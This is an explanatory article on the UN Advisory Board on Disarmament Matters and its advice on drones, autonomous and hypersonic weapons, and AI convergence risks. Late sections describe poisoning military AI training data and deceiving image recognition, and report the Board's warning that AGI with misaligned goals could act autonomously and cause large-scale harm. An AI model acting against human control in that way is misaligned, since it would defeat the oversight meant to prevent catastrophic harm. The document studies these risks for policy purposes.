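# The UN Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters and emerging weapons technologies

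## The Board and the General Assembly's item on science and technology

The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters (the Board) is a group of 15 experts who advise the UN Secretary-General on arms control. It dates from 1978, when the General Assembly, where every UN member state has a vote, held its first special session on disarmament. Since 2013 much of the Board's work has concerned newer technologies: cyber operations, artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology, outer space systems and hypersonic weapons, which are missiles or gliders that manoeuvre in the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. States negotiated most of today's arms control treaties before these technologies took their present form, and it is unclear whether the tools in those treaties can handle them.

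The Assembly also has its own agenda item on science and technology, under which the Secretary-General publishes a regular survey of research with military uses. The survey is easy to confuse with the Board's report because both go to the Assembly as reports of the Secretary-General, and in 2025 they were dated one day apart.

### Members, meetings and mandate

The Secretary-General chooses the members for their personal expertise and considers regional balance. They serve as individuals and do not speak for their governments. The June 2026 membership list from the UN Secretariat's Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), shows 15 nationalities, including those of all five permanent members of the Security Council. The members include Federica Mogherini, a former head of EU foreign policy; Thompson Chengeta, a law professor who works on AI; and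 Karim Haggag, the director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

Judging by their listed posts, the members come mostly from diplomacy, law and policy research, and none works in a laboratory or an engineering firm. The Board relies largely on briefings for technical knowledge. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025) reports that during its 2024–2025 study the Board heard from a quantum researcher at the Czech Technical University, the head of an AI laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from the agencies that monitor nuclear and chemical activities.

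The Board meets twice a year for about three days each time, in Geneva early in the year and in New York in June. D. B. Venkatesh Varma, a retired Indian ambassador, chaired both sessions in 2026. The Secretary-General sets the theme. In recent cycles, each theme has run for two years, with an interim report after the first year and full recommendations after the second. The theme for 2026–2027 is confidence-building, and the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) schedules the recommendations for June 2027.

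The Board's members are also the trustees of UNIDIR, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in Geneva, whose director sits on the Board ex officio. In 2026 they met as trustees on the day before each Board session to review the institute's finances and approve its programme and budget. UNIDIR had 81 staff by mid-2026, but very little of its money comes from the UN's regular budget, which provided $786,500 of its $12.5 million revenue in 2025. Voluntary donors supply most of the rest. The regular budget contribution was cut by 20 per cent for 2026 and no longer covers even the salaries of the director and the executive officer. The trustees have also had to defend the institute's autonomy, because the Secretary-General proposed in September 2025 to consolidate it into UNODA. In June 2026 they endorsed a milder plan for the two to coordinate more closely within their existing mandates.

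The Board has no power over states. It cannot negotiate treaties, and governments do not have to respond to its advice or follow it. Its findings go to the Secretary-General, who passes them to the General Assembly under resolution 38/183 O. Any further action is up to states, working in other bodies. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva exists to negotiate treaties. The Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, and drafts the Assembly's resolutions in that field. All member states belong to the Disarmament Commission, which discusses principles and makes recommendations by consensus. Diplomats call these bodies together the disarmament machinery.

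### India's resolution

The Assembly's item, "Role of science and technology in the context of international security and disarmament", is much older than the reports that the Secretary-General now issues under it. *The role of science and technology in the context of international security* (1992), a United Nations resolution with almost the same name, refers to an earlier resolution of December 1990 and takes note of a Disarmament Commission working group on the subject.

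By 2005 the item was largely about trade. That year's resolution, the United Nations' *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2006), concerned transfers of dual-use goods, which have both peaceful and military uses. The Assembly complained that "ad hoc and exclusive export control regimes", groups of supplier states that coordinate which sensitive goods to withhold, held back developing countries. It urged states to negotiate common guidelines in which everyone would have a say, but did not ask for a survey of new technology.

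United Nations records from 2010 and 2015 show that India later tabled one-page draft decisions under the item instead of full resolutions. The present series of resolutions began on 4 December 2017, when the Assembly adopted resolution 72/28, *Role of science and technology in the context of international security*, without a vote. The Secretary-General's first technology report followed in 2018.

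The United Nations' *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2024) no longer includes the complaint about export control regimes. In it, states recognise a right to technology for peaceful purposes and a need to regulate transfers so that weapons do not spread. They invite one another to use new technology for disarmament, for example to check compliance with treaties, and ask the Secretary-General for an updated report. This softer wording probably helped India find partners on both sides of the old argument. The United Nations' committee report for 2020 lists 31 sponsors, counting India, and the 2024 report lists 44, including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands as well as Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Venezuela. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council sponsored the text in either year.

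The First Committee adopted the resolution on science and technology without a vote in 2020, 2023 and 2024. The 2025 text passed the same way in both the committee and the full Assembly, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a record kept by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. This is unusual. By the United Nations' count, only 14 of the 63 drafts the First Committee adopted in 2025 passed without a recorded vote.

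The resolution does not oblige governments to do anything, so the consensus on it does not show that they agree on what to do about new weapons. Its verbs are "invites", "calls upon" and "encourages", and its one firm request is to the Secretary-General. Even so, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Iran all spoke in 2025 to explain their positions. India itself does not want the item to lead quickly to binding rules. In its statement introducing the 2025 text, India (2025) argued that governments cannot easily control technologies that companies and national programmes develop, and it favoured flexible arrangements, including "soft law", that respect the prerogatives of states and industry.

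### The Secretary-General's technology reports

UNODA prepares the report, whose title begins "Current developments in science and technology" and also refers to their possible effects on security and disarmament. The office also published an expanded edition, *Report of the Secretary-General on current developments in science and technology* (2020), to make the subject better known. In the Pact for the Future, a broad UN declaration of September 2024, world leaders asked the Secretary-General to continue the updates. The UN's page on that commitment, *Action 27(e)*, gives 31 August 2026 as the deadline for the 2026 edition.

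The 2025 edition of the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* covers seven fields. For each, it describes recent developments and then the treaties or talks that deal with them. In the table, ICT stands for information and communications technology, the UN's usual term in its work on cyber operations.

| Field | Examples of developments | Main treaties, forums and arrangements |
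|---|---|---|
| AI and autonomy | Decision support for commanders, swarms, analysis of intelligence data | Expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons; Assembly resolutions |
| Uncrewed systems | Armed drones, loitering munitions, uncrewed boats | UN Register of Conventional Arms; Arms Trade Treaty |
| Digital technologies | Ransomware, attacks on cloud services, quantum computers that could break encryption | UN working group on ICT security, 2021–2025 |
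| Biology and chemistry | AI tools that design proteins, laboratories run remotely, research towards mirror-image organisms | Biological Weapons Convention; Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Space and aerospace | Hypersonic gliders, anti-satellite missiles, satellites that approach other satellites | Outer Space Treaty; Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles; UN working group, 2024–2028 |
| Electromagnetic technologies | Jamming, high-energy lasers, rail guns | Discussion within UN groups on space security |
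| Materials | 3D-printed firearms, nanomaterials, plastic gun parts that are hard to mark | UN Programme of Action on small arms; technical expert group from 2026 |

The right-hand column is very uneven. Biology and chemistry each have a treaty that bans a whole class of weapon, and the parties to each treaty look at new science at a review conference every five years. Quantum technology has no intergovernmental process of its own in the security field. Missiles have stayed on the First Committee's agenda, but the committee has produced no resolution on them since the Assembly adopted resolution 63/55 in 2008. The two arrangements specific to missile technology are voluntary, and one, the Missile Technology Control Regime, has only 35 members.

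States use the reports mainly as a common reference. India calls them a UN flagship product and credits them with helping the Disarmament Commission to discuss emerging technologies. As the sponsor, India is likely to speak well of the series, but its account is plausible because the reports give delegations without large technical staffs a shared description to argue from. In the 2025 edition, the Secretary-General also encouraged states to build regular reviews of science into their disarmament bodies and treaties, and recommended that they find a forum to discuss how the seven fields interact.

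### Two tracks and their points of contact

The Board and the technology reports are largely separate in procedure. The Board's 2025 report came under the Assembly's item 102, on the follow-up to the 1978 special session, and the technology report came under item 99. The two reports are based on different resolutions and have different drafters. UNODA's list of documents from 2018, the first year of the technology report, already shows them as separate papers.

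The Board's work and the General Assembly's item have overlapped several times. In 2018 the Board used the title of the Secretary-General's report as one of its agenda items. In the 2024 resolution, states encouraged the Board to continue discussing the subject. This is the formal link between the two tracks, but it is weak because the resolution's paragraph on this gives the Board no task or deadline. The Board drew on the technology reports in its 2024–2025 study, and its 2025 report refers to the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2024) when mapping the technologies that matter for warfare.

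UNIDIR also connects the Board to the General Assembly's item, and in practice this connection is perhaps stronger. UNIDIR's researchers brief the Board, whose members serve as the institute's trustees. The 2025 technology report, drafted by UNODA, cites UNIDIR work in 11 of its 36 footnotes. The two tracks therefore share a good part of their evidence, so when they agree about a danger, these are not two independent findings.

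### The tools of arms control

The oldest tools are treaty bans and limits. A ban forbids a weapon or an activity outright, while a limit allows it up to a ceiling or under certain conditions. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

Verification means checking whether states keep such promises, for example through inspections, sensors, satellite images and declarations that others can test. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit chemical plants that governments have declared. Verification works best where there is something to see or count, so it suits missile silos much better than software.

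A general-purpose criterion bans a technology by its intended purpose instead of listing prohibited items. The Biological Weapons Convention uses one to prohibit its parties from developing or keeping biological agents of types, or in quantities, that peaceful purposes do not justify. The rule does not go out of date, because it also covers pathogens that nobody had imagined when the treaty opened for signature in 1972, if someone makes them for hostile use. But whether a culture is legal may depend largely on what its owner intends to do with it, which outsiders can only infer.

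Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to check, before using a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A government that buys a drone with target-recognition software would have to ask, among other things, whether its forces could still distinguish soldiers from civilians when using it. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result.

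A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification, a hotline or an exchange of data, that makes misunderstanding less likely but does not limit weapons. In 2024 states launched a global directory of contact points for ICT security, so that a government that suspects a cyber operation knows whom to call in the other government.

The Board noted in its 2025 report that many of the newer technologies are dual-use. This makes them harder to control through bans and inspections. For example, companies are developing satellites that can approach another satellite to inspect, repair or move it, and an operator could use the same manoeuvre to damage it. A ban on the hardware would also end the repair service, and an inspector who examined the satellite before launch might find nothing wrong.

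The other is convergence, the combination of technologies with one another or with existing weapons in ways that create risks none of them poses alone. Drones in current wars are an example. Armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and manufacturers respond by adding AI so that the drone depends less on the link. Each step is a modest change to a familiar device, but if the process goes far enough, the result is a weapon that can keep operating without human contact. Negotiators who deal with drones, jamming and AI separately may miss this.

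## Advice on single technologies, 2013 to 2023

The Board took up emerging technologies in 2013, after several members argued that it should look beyond its usual nuclear and conventional subjects. Over the next ten years it mostly considered one technology at a time. In its advice, it usually asked for a study or proposed that states discuss the matter in a particular forum.

### Drones and autonomous weapons

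At its first session of 2013, the Board had trouble deciding what to discuss. According to the United Nations report on that year's work, drones dominated the discussion, but members disagreed about whether drones differed from crewed aircraft at all. Some thought the real problem was how governments used drones against people on foreign territory, rather than arms control. Others wanted to discuss future machines that would need no pilot.

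By June the Board had sorted such systems into three categories, according to the part that a human plays:

- Human in the loop: a person controls the system, which can carry out delegated tasks by itself.
- Human on the loop: the system can conduct targeting by itself, while a person supervises in real time and can override it.
- Human out of the loop: the system searches for, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human control.

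The Board concluded that armed drones, which all had a remote operator at the time, were not inherently indiscriminate. Concerns about them were therefore mainly about how they were used, which existing law already governed. A fully autonomous weapon, however, might be flawed by design if it could not comply with the laws of war no matter who deployed it. Members also asked whether a machine should ever decide if a person lives or dies. The Board recalled that states already had to conduct weapons reviews under article 36, but it accepted that the new systems might raise new legal problems.

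Some members wanted to prohibit dangerous technologies before armies developed them, and cited the ban on blinding laser weapons as a good example. That ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. The Board named the Convention as a possible forum for talks on fully autonomous weapons, which could lead to a code of conduct, a road map or other tools. The Board also asked the Secretary-General to consider commissioning a study and to stress the dangers of weapons "whose course of action is determined by machine algorithms".

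Talks on autonomous weapons opened under the Convention in 2014. The Board described this in the United Nations report for that year as acceptance of its recommendation, and UNIDIR began its own project on the subject. This is the decade's clearest case of states doing what the Board had proposed, although they had agreed only to discuss the weapons, not to restrict them. It is hard to know how much the Board contributed, because others were asking for the same thing. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a ban, was lobbying governments and also briefed the Board in July 2014.

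The Board's advice on drones had less effect. In 2014 it asked for a study of the difference between military and civilian drones, more openness about targeted strikes, and oversight of strikes outside active battlefields. UNODA published a study of armed drones in 2015. In the United Nations report for 2019, the Board acknowledged a "current lack of interest among Member States" in regulating them. It turned instead to existing arrangements for arms exports, namely the Arms Trade Treaty and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods.

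In the 2014 discussion, members also noted that many trends in different fields were converging, a subject the Board returned to in later work. They cited the blurring line between chemical and biological weapons and the possibility that drones could deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Board asked for the drone study to cover a broader range of technologies, including some in outer space, but did not develop the idea of convergence further at that point.

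New technology could also help states to check compliance. In 2014 the Board considered real-time video and information gathered from the public, but saw problems in validating the data and meeting legal standards of evidence. It was more encouraged by work on ways to inspect the dismantling of nuclear warheads without revealing sensitive information, and praised a joint project by Norway and the United Kingdom. But members acknowledged that the spread of know-how had made it possible to produce weapons of mass destruction that traditional verification could not detect. They recommended a new UN expert panel on verification, as the previous one had met in 2006.

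### Cyberattacks on nuclear facilities and biosecurity

The Board was more hesitant about cyber operations because a UN expert group on ICT security was already working on them. In 2014 the Board agreed to keep to aspects that other bodies had not addressed. By 2016 it had chosen one, the use of cyberattacks by terrorists to cause harm on the scale of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A terrorist group that could not build such a weapon might still, in principle, break into the control systems of a site that holds dangerous material.

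In 2016, according to the United Nations report for that year, the Board narrowed this topic to attacks on nuclear facilities and the threat cyberattacks posed to biosecurity, the protection of dangerous biological material from theft and misuse. No single part of the UN was responsible for the combination of threats. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons each had a role in its own field, as did the Security Council committee that works to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

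Biology had the weakest institutions. The Biological Weapons Convention had no body to verify compliance, only a small support unit in Geneva. The Secretary-General had a mechanism for investigating biological attacks, but could use it only after an attack was alleged. The Convention's general-purpose criterion already made hostile use of a pathogen illegal, so the Board identified a gap in prevention rather than in the law.

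The Board made modest recommendations. It suggested that the Secretary-General raise the danger in major speeches, including a message to the Biological Weapons Convention's review conference that November, and proposed to keep the subject on its agenda. It also saw a need to help developing countries protect critical infrastructure. The UNODA agenda for 2017 includes both narrower topics and the impact of AI on international security. According to UNODA, the Board's two agenda items in 2018 were the Secretary-General's strategic priorities on disarmament and current developments in science and technology.

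### How hypersonic weapons work

In 2016 the Board warned that long-range conventional weapons, including hypersonic ones, could "eventually upset strategic stability", and proposed an international conference of the main states concerned. It also asked UNODA to commission a study with UNIDIR, so that the Board could return to the subject and recommend arms control measures. UNODA and UNIDIR published the study, *Hypersonic Weapons*, in 2019. John Borrie, Amy Dowler and Pavel Podvig wrote it, drawing partly on a closed meeting of officials and independent experts in Geneva in November 2018.

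Long-range ballistic missiles already travel at hypersonic speeds, so speed alone does not make hypersonic weapons new. A ballistic missile's rocket burns only at the start of the flight. The warhead then coasts along an arc, mostly above the atmosphere, so anyone who tracks it for a while can estimate where it will land.

A boost-glide weapon uses a ballistic missile to launch an unpowered glide vehicle, which stays in the upper atmosphere for most of its flight. The vehicle can manoeuvre there, which makes its path harder to predict, and it flies too low for defences that intercept warheads above the atmosphere. Because it flies lower than an ordinary warhead, it also stays below the horizon for longer, so ground radar detects it much later.

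Manoeuvring may also improve accuracy. Intercontinental missiles typically land within a few hundred metres of their targets. That is close enough for a nuclear warhead, but a conventional one needs to land within a few metres. Gliders are difficult to engineer because they have to steer precisely while surviving extreme heat. In August 2011 an American test vehicle reached Mach 20, or 20 times the speed of sound, but soon crashed into the ocean because heat had damaged its surface.

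A hypersonic cruise missile has an engine that propels it through the atmosphere. The engine is usually a scramjet, which takes in air and burns fuel while the air is still moving faster than sound. UNODA and UNIDIR left these missiles out of their study because most had a range of less than 1,000 kilometres. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists and policy experts that works on arms control, covered both kinds of hypersonic weapon in its report on a December 2019 meeting in Geneva (Pugwash, 2020) and distinguished their strategic and tactical roles.

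### The risk of escalation

UNODA and UNIDIR were more concerned with what the other side might believe during a glider's flight than with the damage the glider could do. Early-warning satellites would probably detect the booster's launch, but the glider might then disappear from view for most of its journey, and several governments could be unsure which country it was heading for. The targeted country's government might not know until the last moment whether the glider was aimed at an airfield or at nuclear forces, particularly if the country kept its nuclear and conventional forces at the same sites.

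The type of warhead was also in doubt. The United States had declared that its gliders would carry only conventional warheads, while most analysts expected Russia's Avangard glider to carry nuclear ones, and China's intentions were unclear. Suppose a state used one conventional glider to destroy the control centre of an enemy's missile defences. The enemy would have very little time to decide how to respond and no reliable way of knowing that the warhead was conventional. It might in any case treat the loss of its defences as preparation for a nuclear attack.

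Gliders also create a danger on the attacker's side. A state with only a few in fixed silos might fear losing them all to a first strike, which would give it a reason to keep them on high alert and launch them at the first sign of an attack.

Work in one country also prompted work in others. American work on gliders in the early 2000s probably helped to revive an old Soviet project, and the US withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences gave Russia another reason to pursue it. Advocates in Washington then cited Russian and Chinese tests to argue for more gliders and for new defences against them. Congress provided $75.3 million for hypersonic missile defence for 2018 and $120.4 million for 2019.

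Sceptics reply that existing missiles already pose many of these dangers. *Hypersonic missiles* (Maitre and Delory, 2023) describes the view that the new weapons are more an evolution than a revolution and may not greatly alter the balance between states. The UN study itself contains much of the evidence for this view. Some cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles can already carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. UNODA and UNIDIR expected Russia and the United States to deploy no more than about a dozen gliders each, too few to affect the balance between them. An opinion article in the aviation publication FlightGlobal says that current missiles may present similar problems to a lesser extent, but calls hypersonic weapons game-changers because some sensors might give only seconds of warning.

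The sceptics' arguments about speed and warheads are strong, but their argument about the target is weaker because a ballistic warhead follows a much more predictable path than a glider. If older missiles also pose most of the danger, a treaty on gliders alone would leave much of it in place, and measures that apply to all missiles, such as launch notifications, would do more good.

### What New START covered

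New START was the main treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of Russia and the United States. It counted land-based ballistic missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres, submarine-launched ones with ranges above 600 kilometres, and heavy bombers. Missiles in these ranges counted even if they carried conventional warheads.

The treaty defined a ballistic missile as a weapon with "a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path", which a glider does not have. The US government therefore held that boost-glide systems were outside the treaty, and the Senate adopted an understanding to that effect when it approved ratification. Russia took a similar position on weapons that do not follow ballistic paths, but UNODA and UNIDIR judged that it seemed more willing to reconsider. In practice, Russia later accepted that the treaty applied to Avangard, which it mounts on an older intercontinental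 missile, and showed the system to American inspectors in November 2019.

It is less clear whether the treaty would cover hypersonic cruise missiles. UNODA and UNIDIR state in a footnote that it would, but this is hard to reconcile with their own description of the treaty's categories, which include cruise missiles only indirectly, through bombers equipped to carry long-range nuclear ones. The treaty did not cover any Chinese weapons because China was not a party.

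Russia and the United States extended New START by five years in 2021, the most the treaty allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place. Its expiry ended both the limits and the commission in which either side could raise "a new kind of strategic offensive arm". The treaty's clause on new kinds of arms had offered a way to cover gliders without negotiating a new treaty, but in 2019 neither government had shown any wish to use it.

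### The study's options and what followed

UNODA and UNIDIR considered measures ranging from a complete ban to exchanges of information. The table lists the main ones and the obstacles they faced in 2019.

| Option | What states would do | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral treaty | Ban gliders, or confine them to states that already have them | Would need verification; Conference on Disarmament deadlocked |
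| Treaty among the states developing them | Limit gliders alone or as part of a wider agreement on strategic arms | Different motives, and little trust between the main powers |
| Wider Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Extend to other states the US–Soviet ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | A similar proposal failed in 2007, and the United States was withdrawing |
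| Flight-test ban | Stop testing, permanently or as a first step | States close to deployment might hurry to test first |
| Export controls | Add gliders explicitly to existing control lists | Missile Technology Control Regime had not discussed them at its annual meetings |
| Confidence-building measures | Announce flights, set up crisis hotlines, discuss doctrine, take nuclear forces off high alert | US–Russian arrangements for announcing flights did not include China |

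A binding multilateral treaty would be the most direct solution, but UNODA and UNIDIR thought a broader agreement might be more realistic, because missile defences were one of the reasons for building gliders. The confidence-building measures would require less of governments. For example, states could list gliders explicitly in the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report arms transfers. Experts had set a precedent in 2016 by recommending a subcategory for armed drones, which the Assembly endorsed. But the Register is incomplete, and only 36 states submitted reports for 2017.

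In the study's foreword, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, urged states to act in the "crucial window" before hypersonic weapons were deployed. UNIDIR then developed the findings through a one-day scenario exercise with government representatives, military counsellors and independent experts, described in its *Hypersonic Weapons Table Top Exercise Report* (2019). Russia announced that Avangard had entered service in December 2019, ten months after the study came out. Diplomats were discussing the subject more often, but *Hypersonic weapons*, a bulletin from the non-governmental organisation Article 36, notes that no multilateral arms control body had yet given it focused attention. *Hypersonic Weapons and International Law* (2026), a University of Copenhagen background paper, still describes an absence of effective arms control and lists active development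 programmes in South Korea and Japan.

The Board had intended to make practical recommendations once it had the study. Its report for 2019 contains none on hypersonic weapons.

### Technology in the reports of 2019 to 2023

By 2019 the Board was more worried about the collapse of older agreements than about new weapons. The United Nations report for that year deals mainly with civilian harm in armed conflict and competition between the major powers. Members said arms control should fully account for cyberspace, outer space and AI, but did not say how. They saw more promise in groups of governmental experts, which could work out norms and ways to increase transparency while larger negotiations were blocked.

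For 2020, the Board proposed to discuss possible norms for security in outer space and whether multilateral processes could address developments in biotechnology. By 2023, its attention had moved elsewhere. The United Nations report that year was an urgent call to action on a single strategic issue, at a time of mistrust between states and weakening respect for international law.

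## The 2024–2025 study of how technologies combine

The Board had noticed in 2014 that trends in different fields were converging, and in 2024 it made convergence a main subject of a two-year study. The Secretary-General had asked the Board to identify trends in science and technology that affect peace and security, explore how they interact with weapons, trace the effects that might follow, and suggest ways to govern them. The study covered the period up to 2045, when the UN will be 100 years old.

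### The futures wheel

The Secretary-General wanted a foresight exercise rather than a forecast. The United Nations report for 2024 explains that foresight considers possible, probable and preferable futures to inform decisions now. UNIDIR and UNODA compared several methods for the Board and chose the futures wheel. Participants put one change at the centre of a diagram and write its direct results, called first-order effects, around it. They then ask what each of these would lead to, which gives second-order effects, and repeat the question for third-order effects. The finished wheel helps participants look for policies that would encourage the good effects and limit the bad ones.

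The Board's claims about nuclear command and control fit this method well. The term covers the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state decides on and orders nuclear use. With the introduction of AI into that system at the centre of the wheel, the claims run as follows:

- First order: AI-enabled actions move faster than people can follow, so leaders have less time to decide.
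- Second order: leaders have less time to check a warning, so they are more likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack.
- Third order: states feel pressure to use nuclear weapons first, and a crisis escalates out of control.

Each link is plausible but uncertain. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time, if their government used the minutes saved to deliberate. Anton Khlopkov, a Board member who directs a security research centre in Moscow, told his colleagues that AI could improve early warning as well as create new weaknesses. A futures wheel shows the possible consequences of a change but not their likelihood. The Board gathered the judgement of its members and of invited experts rather than measuring risks, so its findings are best read as a list of dangers that well-informed people consider plausible.

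Varma, then an ordinary member, wrote a paper urging the Board to analyse how technologies interact as well as what each does alone. Members settled on four combinations of particular concern, all involving AI, and the United Nations report for 2025 lists the same four.

### AI and autonomous weapons

A weapon can operate autonomously without AI, but AI lets it do more. According to the United Nations' 2024 technology report, AI could help a weapon recognise targets from sensor data, navigate varied terrain, choose when to fire and learn from earlier missions. In the next edition, the United Nations noted that by July 2025 some states had tested or fielded uncrewed systems that navigate by themselves or move in coordinated swarms.

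The Board feared that such weapons would make wars easier to start, because a government could attack without endangering its own soldiers. They might also make wars harder to de-escalate and weaken civilian oversight of the armed forces.

It was also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough thought. Yi Zeng, the AI researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences who briefed the Board, warned that human control does not always produce a good outcome, particularly when the person has too much information to handle.

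*Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025), a study from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, cites press reports on Gospel and Lavender, two targeting systems that Israel has used in Gaza. The systems suggest targets to officers, who reportedly did not have to check thoroughly why the system had chosen a target. Because these systems do not fire weapons, a human was still in the loop under the Board's 2013 categories. If the press reports are accurate, that human may have added very little control.

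This makes "human control" a weak safeguard unless governments define it more precisely. Cindy Vestergaard of the Stimson Center, a US research institute, also briefed the Board. In *A Critical Juncture* (2025), she observes that regulators seldom discuss when, where and at which points in a chain of decisions a person most needs to intervene.

### AI and the life sciences

AI can help scientists to predict how proteins and small molecules behave and to design new ones. Robots can do some of the laboratory work, and some laboratories let customers run experiments remotely. Together these tools speed up medical research, but they could also reduce the skill and money someone would need to develop a biological or chemical weapon.

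Vestergaard describes an experiment in which researchers used an AI tool built for drug research to search for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it identified 40,000, including nerve agents. The experiment shows how easily people can repurpose a peaceful tool. But identifying a molecule on a computer is only one step towards a weapon, so the result does not show that an amateur could make these substances.

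More recent evidence is still preliminary. The United Nations' 2025 technology report warns that AI design tools may help people develop agents that escape export controls. It adds that AI companies and several national AI safety institutes have begun to assess how much their models increase biological risks. The institutes' work suggested that governments need to pay more attention, but the Secretary-General did not quantify the risk.

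The Board was also concerned that new biological agents might converge with chemical ones, which could complicate arms control because states regulate biological and chemical weapons through separate treaties. Toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, already fall into both categories. The Biological Weapons Convention covers them by name, and scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons ran a working group on analysing them until 2023. As chemists and biologists share more of their tools, more substances are likely to fall into both categories.

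A more distant possibility in synthetic biology, the design of new or altered living things, is a mirror organism, whose molecules would be mirror images of the natural ones. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* against doing so, because mirror bacteria could endanger all life on Earth. The Board took up their warning in its 2025 report and described risks of this kind as unprecedented and "perhaps existential". But the technology report of the same month called mirror life largely theoretical, although research on mirror-image molecules is advancing steadily.

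Mirror organisms are hard to address through arms control because the danger does not depend on hostile intent. The general-purpose criterion in the Biological Weapons Convention would forbid making them as weapons, but it would probably not stop a laboratory from creating them for peaceful research and then losing control of them.

### AI, ICT and outer space

The Board named this combination in both years but said little about how it works. Its members pointed out that civilian life depends more and more on satellites, and that military competition in orbit could therefore have devastating consequences.

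The mechanism is clearer in other sources. Armed forces use satellites for early warning, navigation, targeting and communications. An attacker may be able to deprive an enemy of these services by jamming the signals, without destroying the satellite. According to the 2024 technology report, jamming and similar methods had already disrupted satellite broadcasts and navigation. AI makes these attacks more adaptable. The 2025 edition describes "cognitive electronic warfare", in which software senses surrounding signals and adjusts its response in real time without waiting for an operator.

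AI could also help an attacker choose targets. Ellison and colleagues describe Agatha, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA and industry. It is meant to distinguish early-warning and intelligence satellites from commercial ones by detecting small differences in how they behave. This would be equally useful for monitoring what is in orbit and for planning an attack on an enemy's early-warning and intelligence satellites.

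The main danger is that early-warning satellites are used in both conventional and nuclear war. If a country loses some of them during a conventional conflict, its leaders may reasonably suspect that a nuclear strike is imminent.

### AI, ICT and nuclear weapons

The Board treated this combination as the most urgent because nuclear weapons are so destructive. Besides the problem of speed, AI may give leaders false information, possibly because of an enemy's actions.

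Data poisoning means inserting false or misleading material into an AI system's training data. For example, an enemy might mislabel some of the satellite images that a state uses to train a system to spot mobile missile launchers. The system may then overlook real launchers or report ones that are not there. Operators may not notice, because many AI systems are "black boxes" whose reasoning people cannot follow. An enemy can also deceive a system without tampering with its data. Ellison and colleagues cite NATO research in which image recognition confused tanks with cars and missed tents entirely.

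The Board also warned that a cyberattack on nuclear command systems, early-warning networks or launch procedures would be extremely escalatory. Such attacks are hard to carry out because the most sensitive systems have no connection to outside networks. An intelligence agency might spend years placing a person inside, with no guarantee of success. Ellison and colleagues therefore expect cyberattacks to support physical attacks more often than to replace them.

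The handover of nuclear decisions to machines also predates modern AI. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. One of its designers explained in 2009 that an official had to switch it on during a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors to detect signs of a nuclear explosion, and checked whether military leaders could still communicate. If they could not, it passed launch authority to a crew in a bunker. Perimeter needed only a few if-then rules, and people still made the final decision. Ellison and colleagues consider an AI version technically feasible and by far the most destabilising use of AI in this field.

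France, the United Kingdom and the United States have committed to human control over nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 China and the United States pledged that AI would not replace human control over nuclear weapons. These commitments address machines that launch weapons by themselves, but they offer less protection against poisoned data or automation bias, since a person with full authority can still act on a false warning.

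### Risks outside the four combinations

Hypersonic weapons are not on the Board's list, although the Board asked for a study of them in 2016. They appear in its 2024 report only through Khlopkov's presentation, which grouped them with AI and quantum technologies as developments that could either stabilise or destabilise international security.

Quantum computers are not on the list either, although the Board discussed them in both years. It worried mainly that they could break the encryption that protects military communications and critical infrastructure. Part of this danger exists before anyone builds a powerful enough machine, because a government or criminal group can copy encrypted messages now and store them until it can read them. Specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". But the Board also thought that quantum communication might let states share information securely and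 in real time.

Some of the harm that most troubled members came from much simpler technology. Carolina Ricardo, who heads the Sou da Paz Institute in Brazil, spoke about 3D-printed and other privately made guns, which the police often cannot trace. Firearms account for about 40 per cent of homicides worldwide and up to 67 per cent in the Americas. The Board used the term "vernacular" technologies for improvised weapons and ordinary products adapted for fighting, such as commercial drones carrying explosives. These were already killing people in 2024, whereas much of what the Board feared from its four combinations had not yet happened.

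### Artificial general intelligence

Members disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual tasks. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, considered its arrival a pivotal concern. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side being able to roughly predict how the other will behave, and she argued that AGI could make nuclear decisions less predictable. Jean-Marie Guéhenno, a former head of UN peacekeeping, thought AGI was "still a long way off". He was more concerned about the power that a few states and very large companies already held through their control of technology and data.

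The two positions are compatible, since Gottemoeller was describing consequences and Guéhenno was estimating timing. In its final report, the Board warned that AGI might act autonomously and cause large-scale harm if its goals did not match human values or people controlled it poorly. It also expected that governments, scientists and companies would need to discuss safeguards, including "kill switches", before the technology became widespread. In 2024, members had also thought that a shared fear of AGI might persuade rival states to cooperate.

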